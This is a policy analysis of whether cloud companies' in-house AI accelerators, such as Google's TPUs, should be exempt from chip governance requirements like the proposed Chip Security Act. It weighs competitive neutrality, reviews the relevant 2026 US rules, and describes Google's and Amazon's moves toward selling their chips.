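# Exempting in-house cloud chips from AI chip governance rules: effects on competition

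## What are captive AI chips, and what would a competitively neutral rule be?

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models in a data center. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Accelerators attract governments as a point of control because companies train a leading AI model on tens or hundreds of thousands of them at once. They are also easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, because they are physical objects that very few factories can make.

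The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were nonetheless smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Moving an exported chip to a country or user that isn't allowed to have it is called diversion. One proposed remedy is to require governance features, which are functions in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that let someone verify or limit where or how the chip is used.

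Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI accelerators mainly for their own data centers, although discussion of chip governance features usually starts with Nvidia. A government could exempt these in-house chips from a rule. That would save three of the world's largest companies a cost that their suppliers and smaller rivals would still have to pay.

### How the two kinds of chip reach a data center

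A merchant chip is an accelerator that its designer means to sell to other companies. Nvidia and AMD are the main designers, and neither runs its own chip factories. Nvidia sends a finished design to a fabricator, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the silicon. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro mounts the chips on boards and builds the boards into racks. The racks then go, directly or through a distributor, to a buyer such as a cloud company, an AI laboratory, a university or a government. Ownership can change several times on the way, and the buyer can resell the chips years later.

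A captive chip is an accelerator that a company designs for its own data centers and does not sell, though customers may rent time on it. Captive chips and chips made for sale go through much the same early steps, including manufacture at the same factories. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that TSMC makes recent in-house accelerators for Google, Amazon and Microsoft on its 3-nanometer process. After that, captive chips take a different route. Contract manufacturers assemble them into servers to the designer's order, and the servers go into the designer's own data centers. No distributor handles the servers, and no outside buyer takes ownership of them.

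Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is the oldest of the three main families. Google announced it in May 2016, and according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), it delivered 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs at inference, which means running a trained model. Later generations also train models, in supercomputers made of linked chips that Google calls pods. Amazon rents its Trainium accelerator to customers through Amazon Web Services. Microsoft uses its Maia accelerator to run AI models in its Azure data centers. Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside companies, so "captive" describes the group less accurately than it once did.

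Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the main hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale. They are also integrated clouds, because they both design and operate accelerators. A neocloud is a smaller cloud company, such as CoreWeave, that buys merchant accelerators, mostly Nvidia's, and rents them out. It has no in-house chips to use instead.

The hyperscalers also buy Nvidia's chips in very large numbers. Merchant and captive accelerators can therefore sit in the same building under the same security, and an exemption for captive chips would treat them differently only because of who designed them.

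### What the governance features do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some, such as export controls and customer identity checks, require no special chip features. There are four features that a rule might require on or around a chip.

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. Using several servers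 narrows the area. Software can do this on chips that already have secure key storage, such as Nvidia's H100, and Ansari rates that version as near-term. A version that strongly resists tampering needs new hardware.

Tamper evidence shows an inspector whether someone has opened a device. It requires a physical seal or enclosure, which software cannot provide, but it does not require a new chip design. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use would be fairly simple to adapt.

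Metering counts the work a chip does, such as clock cycles or arithmetic operations, so that an outsider can check how much computing went into a model. The H100 already has such counters, and new firmware could report their values. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a dishonest owner, because the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible to firmware. A meter that the owner cannot falsify needs new hardware and more research.

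Under licensing, a chip needs a cryptographic key that is good for a set amount of computation. When the key expires, the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains another. In one design Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and Aarne think firmware could add a simple version of licensing to existing accelerators. A version that resists tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip needs new hardware.

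Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Any rule that takes effect sooner has to rely on software, firmware, seals and inspections. These are roughly the options in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes.

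A firmware safeguard may not provide the same assurance on a captive chip as on a merchant chip. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the device itself, and a chip with Secure Boot accepts only firmware that carries its manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its merchant chips, and the customers who buy them cannot alter it. With a captive chip, Google would be signing the firmware that reports on Google. O'Gara and colleagues stress that location checks fail if the owner can read the chip's secret key, and an owner that also designed the chip is better placed than most to make that possible. This is an inference from how the features work, and there is no evidence that a cloud company has done anything of the sort.

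### Competitive neutrality

The idea of competitive neutrality comes from debates about government-owned businesses. A state-owned company may pay less tax than its private rivals, borrow cheaply on the government's credit, or be exempt from rules that they must follow. *Competitive Neutrality* (2012), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly rich countries, defines neutrality as a market in which nobody has "undue competitive advantages or disadvantages". The main economic reason for neutrality is efficiency, because when a rule handicaps some producers, the work no longer goes to those who can do it best.

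Whether a rule is competitively neutral depends mostly on which advantages count as "undue", and the OECD acknowledges that this depends on perceptions. An advantage that compensates a company for a special obligation is not normally undue. For example, a postal service that must deliver to remote villages at a loss can receive a subsidy for doing so without violating competitive neutrality.

In 2021 the OECD's members adopted a broader version of competitive neutrality. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* explains that this version covers regulation as well as state ownership, and calls for a level playing field whatever an enterprise's "ownership, location or legal form". Those are only examples, and the reasoning extends fairly easily to a difference the list doesn't mention, which is whether a company sells a product or keeps it for itself. If two products do the same job, and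 a rule burdens one of them for a reason unrelated to the rule's purpose, the rule distorts the choice between them.

Captive chips compete with merchant chips in two ways, even though nobody sells them. They compete in the rental market, where a customer who wants computing power can rent time on Google's TPUs or on Nvidia GPUs from a neocloud. They also compete for space in the cloud companies' own data centers. When Amazon installs its Trainium chips, Nvidia, AMD or a startup loses a possible sale. A rule that adds cost or delay only to merchant chips would affect both the customer's choice and Amazon's, though how much is a separate question.

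The nearest parallel in the OECD toolkit concerns television. Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, consulted on a proposal to make satellite companies install a hybrid set-top box in subscribers' homes. The rule would not have applied to cable companies, even though they belonged to the same regulated category of service. According to Brazil's own account, which the toolkit quotes, the mandate would have strongly distorted competition, and Anatel decided against it.

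The toolkit accepts exceptions that are transparent, narrow and tied to a clear policy objective. It also accepts rules that treat large and small companies differently in order to promote competition. In its examples from network industries, however, the extra obligations fall on the vertically integrated company, which controls a key facility and also competes with the companies that depend on it. An exemption for captive chips would instead reduce the integrated company's obligations. The comparison is inconclusive because those examples concern companies with substantial market power over infrastructure, but it means an exemption would need some justification other than promoting competition.

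### Two tests that can disagree

The simplest test of neutrality is whether the same rule applies to every chip. Any accelerator above a given performance level would have to carry the feature, regardless of who designed it or where it is installed. Anatel's set-top box proposal would have failed a similar test.

A subtler test is whether a rule imposes the same burden per unit of risk. The same wording can burden companies very differently depending on their situation, as a Czech case in the toolkit illustrates. A 2016 law against tax evasion required retailers to register sales electronically and send the payment details to the tax authority. Online shops often did not have those details at the time of sale, because some customers paid on delivery, so the government kept the law's purpose but let these shops report once the payment had gone through. Under the same approach, chips with a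 lower risk of diversion would carry lighter obligations.

A hypothetical example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a governance feature costs $50 per chip and that, without any rule, 2 in 100 merchant chips would be diverted, compared with 1 in 1,000 captive chips. Dividing the cost per chip by the chance of diversion gives the cost for each diversion the rule could prevent.

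| Rule | Burden on merchant chips, per diversion at stake | Burden on captive chips, per diversion at stake | Same rule? | Same burden per unit of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 feature on every chip | $2,500 | $50,000 | Yes | No |
| $50 feature on merchant chips, $2.50 of paperwork on captive chips | $2,500 | $2,500 | No | Yes |
| $50 feature on merchant chips, nothing on captive chips | $2,500 | $0 | No | No |

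The paperwork in the middle row might be an attestation, a company's formal statement that its chips are accounted for and under its control. With these numbers, a uniform rule is 20 times as heavy on captive chips relative to the risk they pose, so a hyperscaler could fairly object. But the exemption, in the last row, fails both tests. Lower risk supports a lighter duty, but it supports removing the duty only if the risk is zero or so small that even the cheapest check would be a waste.

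No published analysis of an exemption for captive chips appears to exist. The closest is a passage on gaming chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). It acknowledges that the best gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-center ones, but argues that legal and practical obstacles discourage their use in large clusters and that a single buyer trying to stockpile enough of them would stand out. Consumer GPUs could therefore probably go without the guarantee hardware. This argument does not transfer well to TPUs, which Google links into some of the largest AI supercomputers. A case for exempting captive chips has to rest instead on the fact that they never leave their designer's custody.

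Custody reduces only some risks, however. A chip that is never sold is plausibly safer than one that passes through distributors if the rule is meant to stop smuggling. But if the rule is meant to check how much computing a company puts into its most powerful models, the risk lies with whoever trains them, and O'Gara and colleagues would aim such checks at the few frontier developers. Google is one of them, and it trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Under such a metering rule, a captive chip is no less risky than a merchant one, and both tests call for treating them the same way.

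## Do the rules of late 2026 exempt captive chips?

No American rule in force or close to passage in December 2026 exempts captive chips as such, but the main bill is still fairly favorable to the companies that own them. It does not cover chips inside the United States. For chips abroad, it offers an option with lighter requirements to US-headquartered companies that keep their chips under their own control. Google's TPUs in its own data centers fit that option almost perfectly, as do the Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's.

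### The Chip Security Act's status

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing in Congress to a mandate for governance features. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether AI chips sent abroad have ended up in a forbidden country. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the main provisions on Asia in both versions.

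Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. He first signaled his support on December 3, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. As of December 4, they had not released its final version. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though negotiators could still change its wording.

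Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman offered to the House's defense bill on June 28, contains a full text. Earlier versions were stricter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, extends the deadline for the main requirement from 180 days to one year and requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment calls for it to the extent consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department will write itself.

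The list of methods for Commerce to study also shrank. The June text no longer includes ways to check what a chip is working on or to disable chips that smugglers have obtained. The bill is now about where chips are and does not provide for metering or licensing.

### A shipment triggers the requirement, and no sale is necessary

Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce has one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered product that is "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country". The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern. Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names.

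The amendment takes its definitions of these three events from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporting a chip means sending it out of the United States in any manner. Re-exporting it means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. None of these definitions depends on a sale, so the requirement also applies when Google ships TPUs to its own data center in Finland.

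TSMC makes TPUs in Taiwan, so a TPU bound for Finland might never pass through the United States. US export controls can still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which can cover foreign-made items that are the product of US technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that Commerce has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips. A direct shipment from Taiwan to Finland would then count as a re-export.

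Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim in similarly broad terms. According to Faisal, she said at a hearing on December 3 that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill is looser than that, because some of the mechanisms it permits involve no tag.

The requirement applies to movements of chips, so it probably doesn't cover accelerators already installed abroad until someone moves them or they change hands. This would help any company with many accelerators abroad, whether TPUs or GPUs.

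The rules cover products in certain export-control categories, regardless of who designed the chip. Category 3A090 is for chips above set levels of computing performance, 4A090 is for computers that contain them, and 5A002.z is for equipment that also has encryption functions. The amendment adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centers, as well as network switches and ordinary processors "that are not graphics processing units or similar products". A TPU is not a graphics processor, so a company might argue that it is not a "similar" product either and is therefore exempt. That argument looks weak, because TPUs do the same work as graphics processors and are also used in data centers.

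This kind of argument would have been stronger under the 2025 draft, which let Commerce narrow the bill to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use" and said that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to cover products that were not. Nobody markets a purely captive chip, so a cloud company could have argued that its in-house accelerators were outside the bill, even though they only run AI in data centers. The June 2026 text closes this gap by saying "designed or marketed" in both places. No public evidence shows why the drafters added "designed", but in practice it is the most important change for captive chips.

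### Who has to comply, and what Commerce cannot demand

Huizenga's amendment does not clearly assign the duty to anyone. It exempts companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, but a company that also designs them can have an obligation. Google is covered on the same terms as Nvidia. Beyond that, Commerce must ask for public comment on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement".

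This uncertainty matters more for merchant chips. Google or its subsidiaries design, export, own and operate the TPUs in Google's data centers, so it makes little difference which of them the final rule names. For an Nvidia GPU, the duty could fall on Nvidia, the server maker, a distributor or the buyer, and each would prefer that it fell on another. These companies would also have to agree on what information each gives the others.

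The largest exclusion is for covered products in the United States, since nothing in the bill directs Commerce to apply any requirement to them. A TPU in Iowa and an Nvidia GPU that a neocloud runs in Texas are both outside the bill, so it treats the two kinds of chip equally within the country.

The bill also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area). Neither Nvidia nor Google would have to redesign a chip to verify its location, because the remaining methods are software, firmware and procedures.

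The limit on physical changes applies only to location verification, however, and Commerce may add "enhanced" mechanisms later. If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the schedule would be as follows:

- **Late July 2027:** Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose.
- **Late September 2027:** Commerce publishes a proposed rule.
- **End of December 2027:** the final rule and the main requirement are due.
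- **End of December 2028:** Commerce finishes its first study of enhanced mechanisms, such as better protection against tampering.
- **End of December 2030:** this is the latest date for requiring any that come out of the first study.

A costly difference between merchant and captive chips is more likely to arise at the enhanced stage, because a mandate could then begin to affect chip design.

### Commerce can vary the requirement by company

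Commerce may require mechanisms that differ "by geographical region and by party", but must base the differences on national security interests, foreign policy objectives and its own assessment of diversion risk. The July 2025 draft had no such clause.

This is the most likely route to special treatment for captive chips. Commerce could decide that Google, Amazon and Microsoft present little risk of diversion and require only paperwork from them, but location checks from everyone else. It could also do the reverse, or sort companies by their compliance records. The bill gives it very wide discretion, and the bill's criteria do not include competition between American companies.

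The clause allows the mechanism to vary, but it does not obviously let Commerce require none. The main requirement covers "any" covered product that goes abroad, so a complete exemption for captive chips outside the United States would seem to need the bill's separate waiver power.

The waiver is poorly suited to exempting captive chips. Before using it, the secretary of commerce must determine that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that other export-control powers have not solved the problem of foreign chips that are free of the requirement. The secretary must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days ahead. The 2025 draft set the notice period at seven days and required Commerce to first try extending its controls to the foreign chips.

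The waiver is meant to protect American chips from foreign ones, such as Huawei's. If Google argued that its TPUs never leave its custody, that would not support any of the three findings. Commerce could more easily waive the requirement for all chips, including merchant chips, if foreign rivals were gaining customers by selling chips without the features.

Commerce also has to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are with American ones, and its initial study has to analyze costs. None of the studies the bill orders would compare the burden on neoclouds with that on hyperscalers, or the burden on Nvidia with that on Google.

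### The attestation option

The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly and gives examples. Commerce could require periodic on-site audits or inventories, or location verification through a trusted server. It could also accept periodic attestations, or other mechanisms that show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

Attestations may come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce determines to be reliable. The US company or its subsidiary must also certify, in a way that others can verify, that it keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control" over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

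The narrower version in the 2025 draft called the statements certifications, allowed them only from US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, and did not mention repair or disposal. The 2026 text admits reliable foreign companies in principle, but its condition about continuous control still mentions only US-headquartered entities and their subsidiaries. This could mean either that a reliable foreign company faces no such condition, or that it cannot meet the condition and so cannot use the option. Commerce would have to settle this in its rule.

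A cloud company also cannot insist on attestation or choose the cheapest mechanism because, as Rehman points out, Commerce decides which one applies. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which gives a dishonest owner time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Attestations are periodic too, and they need not involve an outside visitor. Their value depends on how strictly Commerce interprets "verifiably". Commerce could require serial numbers and maintenance logs, or it could accept a signed annual letter, which would leave a hyperscaler in almost the same position as an outright exemption.

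Even under this option, Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or overseeing the chip. Any violation of the bill would also count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, so a company that attested falsely would risk the penalties for breaking export controls.

### It favors a type of operator

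The attestation option applies regardless of who designed the chip. Microsoft can attest to both its own Maia accelerators and the Nvidia GPUs in the same foreign data center. CoreWeave, which has its headquarters in New Jersey, could do the same for GPUs at its own foreign sites. A French or Malaysian cloud company that looks after its chips just as carefully would first have to persuade Commerce that it is reliable.

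Control is harder to establish when several companies share a site. An American company might own chips abroad in a building that a local partner operates, and it is unclear whether the owner would then have continuous control of the chips' operation. Repair can raise a similar problem for merchant chips. A hyperscaler that returns a faulty GPU to its supplier temporarily gives up custody, and the bill's wording on repair covers only work that the attesting company does or directly supervises. A company that designs its own accelerators may find it easier to keep repairs in-house, which would give captive chips a small advantage. This advantage is an inference, and it is uncertain because hyperscalers also use contractors to build and service their own hardware.

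The option can still favor captive chips on average, because of where the chips go. Suppose Google and Nvidia each send 1,000 accelerators abroad. All of Google's go to its own data centers, while 400 of Nvidia's go to American cloud companies and 600 to foreign ones. Google could cover its whole shipment by attestation, but only 400 of Nvidia's chips would be clearly eligible. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold whenever a merchant designer sells to foreign operators and an integrated cloud company uses its chips only in its own data centers.

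### Six cases

The table applies Huizenga's amendment to six chips. It assumes that Commerce accepts attestations from established US companies, which the bill permits but does not require, and that each foreign shipment occurs after the rule takes effect.

| Chip | Does the requirement apply? | Likely way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| TPU in Google's site in Iowa | No, because the chip is in the United States | None needed |
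| TPU in Google's own site in Finland | Yes. Shipping it there is an export or re-export, even without a sale | Attestation by Google or its Finnish subsidiary |
| TPU sold to a US buyer | No, as long as it stays in the United States. It applies if the buyer later sends the chip abroad | None needed at home. After an export, attestation by the buyer if it is US-headquartered and keeps control |
| TPU sold abroad to a foreign buyer | Yes | Audits or location verification, or attestation if Commerce finds the buyer reliable |
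| Nvidia GPU in Microsoft's site in Sweden | Yes | Attestation by Microsoft or its Swedish subsidiary |
| Nvidia GPU sold to a Malaysian neocloud | Yes | Audits or location verification, or attestation if Commerce finds the neocloud reliable |

The TPU in Finland and the GPU in Sweden get the same treatment, although one is a captive chip and the other a merchant chip. The TPU sold to a foreign buyer and the GPU sold to the Malaysian neocloud both get the same, heavier treatment. Google would lose the benefit of attestation as soon as it handed a TPU to a foreign customer. Like Nvidia, it would then have to find a way to verify the location of a chip it no longer controls.

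This is more competitively neutral than exempting captive chips outright. The bill uses both control of a chip, which is obviously connected to diversion, and the location of headquarters, which is less closely connected.

### The November rule on remote access

While Congress negotiated, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published a rule on November 19, 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. The rule affects how companies may use captive chips but does not require governance features.

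In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and it confirmed this in 2014. As a result, export controls did not stop data centers from renting computing power to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Outsiders mostly use captive chips by renting them, so this gap covered nearly all outside use of TPUs and Trainium, as well as rented Nvidia GPUs. The new rule's stated aim is to treat remote access more like physical shipment, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

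The rule requires a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows that they will go into a data center providing a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than companies use to train a leading model.

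A data center can also come under the rule without receiving new chips. If it starts to serve such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027 to get one or risk future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores and social media companies.

This part of the rule has no apparent exception for American cloud companies. If Google rented enough TPUs in Finland to a Chinese company, it would need a license, just as a neocloud would for renting out GPUs. Google would need the license even if it kept custody of the chips, because this part of the rule concerns who uses them. Large companies may reach the threshold sooner. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to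 share work as one system. A hyperscaler with many linked sites would have more computing power counted than a neocloud with one building.

Another part of the rule does distinguish between companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the rule, exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that certain reports are made. According to Morrison Foerster, the party shipping the chips makes those reports.

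Of the six chips in the table, only the GPU for the Malaysian neocloud would need this license. No license would be needed if Microsoft ordered the same GPU for a data center in Malaysia, if Google sent a TPU to its own site there, or if CoreWeave sent a GPU to one of its own. Neither the rule's official summary nor Morrison Foerster's account of it distinguishes captive chips from merchant ones. Like the attestation option, the exception favors American operators regardless of whose chips they use.

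The exception helps merchant chip designers less than companies that keep their chips in-house, though. A license requirement can delay or block Nvidia's sales to Malaysian customers, while the TPUs that Google keeps go only to Google, which qualifies for the exception. If a Malaysian startup's usual neocloud is still waiting for a license, the startup might rent computing power from an American cloud's local site instead. The American cloud would gain a customer, which it might serve on captive chips. How often this would happen is unknown, because the rule is only a few weeks old.

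### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia has put a tracking requirement on some of its customers without waiting for Congress. Faisal reports that on November 30 the company said neocloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software that can track processors for US government audits. At the December 3 hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China.

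The requirement falls on roughly the same operators that the bill and the November rule treat most strictly. As reported, it does not extend to hyperscalers. Because it is private, it applies only to Nvidia's customers. It does not affect AMD's accelerators, or a TPU or Trainium chip in its designer's own data center. A foreign neocloud that disliked the software could in principle buy another company's chips, whereas a legal requirement would apply to any covered accelerator it bought.

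Nvidia's decision could also reduce the effect of the Chip Security Act. If foreign neoclouds already have to run tracking software, a legal duty to verify location would add less to their costs, provided Commerce accepts Fleet Intelligence as a chip security mechanism. The bill's example of location verification involves "a trusted landmark server" and secure software or firmware, and Commerce would have to decide whether a system run by the chip's own designer is trustworthy enough. It would face the same question if Google sold TPUs abroad and offered to track them itself.

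## Are TPUs, Trainium and Maia still captive?

Of the three chip families, only Microsoft's Maia still fits the term "captive" well. Google began selling TPUs for customers' own data centers in 2026, and Amazon plans to start selling Trainium in late 2027. Both companies also use the same chips themselves and rent them out, so an exemption for chips that their designer does not sell would cover some TPUs and Trainium chips but not others.

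### Google's path from internal use to sales

Google designed the first TPUs for internal needs such as voice recognition and language translation, according to Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). It later trained and ran its Gemini models on them, and rented them to Google Cloud customers. For years, renting was almost the only way for an outsider to use a TPU.

That changed on April 29, 2026, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company would start delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers" for use in their own data centers. The transcript, Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), gives two reasons. Financial trading firms and some frontier AI labs wanted TPUs on their own premises, and higher volumes would help Google pay for the next generation of chips. The chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expected a small part of the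 revenue from these agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

Google's cloud revenue for the second quarter of 2026 included outside sales of TPUs for the first time, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. In the third quarter, cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026). A TPU system combines the chips with storage, networking and software.

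Google may now be designing TPUs for outside buyers. In April it introduced its eighth generation, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, and on November 9 it added TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026), judges that the two newest suit private data centers more than the cloud. If Google designed them mainly for sale, they are merchant chips, even if it also keeps some for itself.

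Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. That figure does not separate customers who own TPUs from those who rent them.

### Anthropic, Meta and Blackstone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the largest known outside user of TPUs. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to one million of them. The expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars and would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic described this as greater use of Google Cloud, which suggests it would rent the chips. But IEEE ComSoc reports that Kurian has since named Anthropic as a customer that buys TPU systems for its own data centers.

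Anthropic also gets some of its TPUs through Fluidstack, a data-center startup. Google made a deal with Fluidstack to help deliver them and guaranteed billions of dollars of the related leases and debt, according to The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push*. Google therefore carries some of the financial risk of data centers that it doesn't run. It is unclear how many of Anthropic's TPUs come through each of the three routes.

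Meta now serves AI models to its users from TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, published in October 2026, describes them as chips that Google has sold. Outsiders could not easily tell a sale from a long lease, though, and the difference would matter a great deal under a rule based on sales.

The third arrangement is a cloud-computing joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone. In September 2026, Kurian listed it as one of three ways Google makes money from TPUs, alongside rental and direct sales. It may be the venture The Information reported on in February, in which an unidentified large investment firm would fund a company that leased TPUs to others. Google was also talking to lenders about special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold an asset, which would borrow money to buy TPUs and lease them out.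 Google has to organize such financing itself because TPUs, unlike GPUs, have no established market.

The most detailed public sales forecast comes from Brian Nowak, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley. On August 24, 2026, Nowak predicted the following sales of TPU systems, not counting cloud rental, as IEEE ComSoc reports:

| Period | TPU systems sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | No figure given |
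| 2027 | 3.2 gigawatts | $84 billion |
| 2028 | 4.2 gigawatts | $108 billion |

This works out at about $26 billion per gigawatt. The 2027 figure is about two-thirds of what Google Cloud would earn in a year at its latest quarterly pace. It is one analyst's estimate, and Google has published no comparable target, but Ashkenazi's comments also point to a sharp increase in 2027. Even if TPU sales reach only half of Nowak's estimate, they will be too large to treat as a minor exception to in-house use.

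### Neoclouds do not want TPUs

However, much of the market has shown little interest in TPUs. In early May 2026, executives at three leading neoclouds, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt them soon. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of Nebius, said that 99% of the demand Nebius sees is for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few prospective customers who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell to 90%, it would be hard not to focus on that 90%. In 2025 Google discussed putting TPUs in the data centers of CoreWeave and another neocloud, Crusoe, but the talks produced little.

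These executives are not neutral, because Nvidia is the main supplier to all three companies, a key investor in them and in some cases a major customer. Anyone who wants TPUs also has little reason to ask a company known for renting out GPUs, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to demand elsewhere. Still, the companies' refusal to buy TPUs is good evidence that TPUs have not become a general-purpose product like Nvidia's GPUs. Google's outside sales go to a fairly small number of customers who are willing to adapt their software.

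Google also has a reason to hold chips back. Pichai told investors in April that the company was short of computing power and that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. Google cannot use or rent out a TPU it has sold. In July, Ghoshal reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026) that the business was only starting to move beyond the cloud and that Google was still keeping most TPUs for itself.

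The software obstacle is getting smaller. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, while TPUs long depended on JAX, Google's own framework. Tom's Hardware reports that new versions of two popular programs for running models work with PyTorch on TPUs, mostly without rewriting. Boroditsky also expects customers to use a wider variety of chips in the long run.

### Amazon plans to sell Trainium from late 2027

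Amazon has not yet sold Trainium to anyone. In an April 2026 shareholder letter, Amazon said that it earned money from its chips only through EC2, its server rental service, but that it was "quite possible" it would sell racks of them to others. In June Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips, confirmed that talks with potential buyers had begun. *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), an article on the Russian site ServerNews that cites Bloomberg, adds that DeSantis pointed to growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing. Buyers seeking local control would want to have the chips themselves rather than rent them through EC2.

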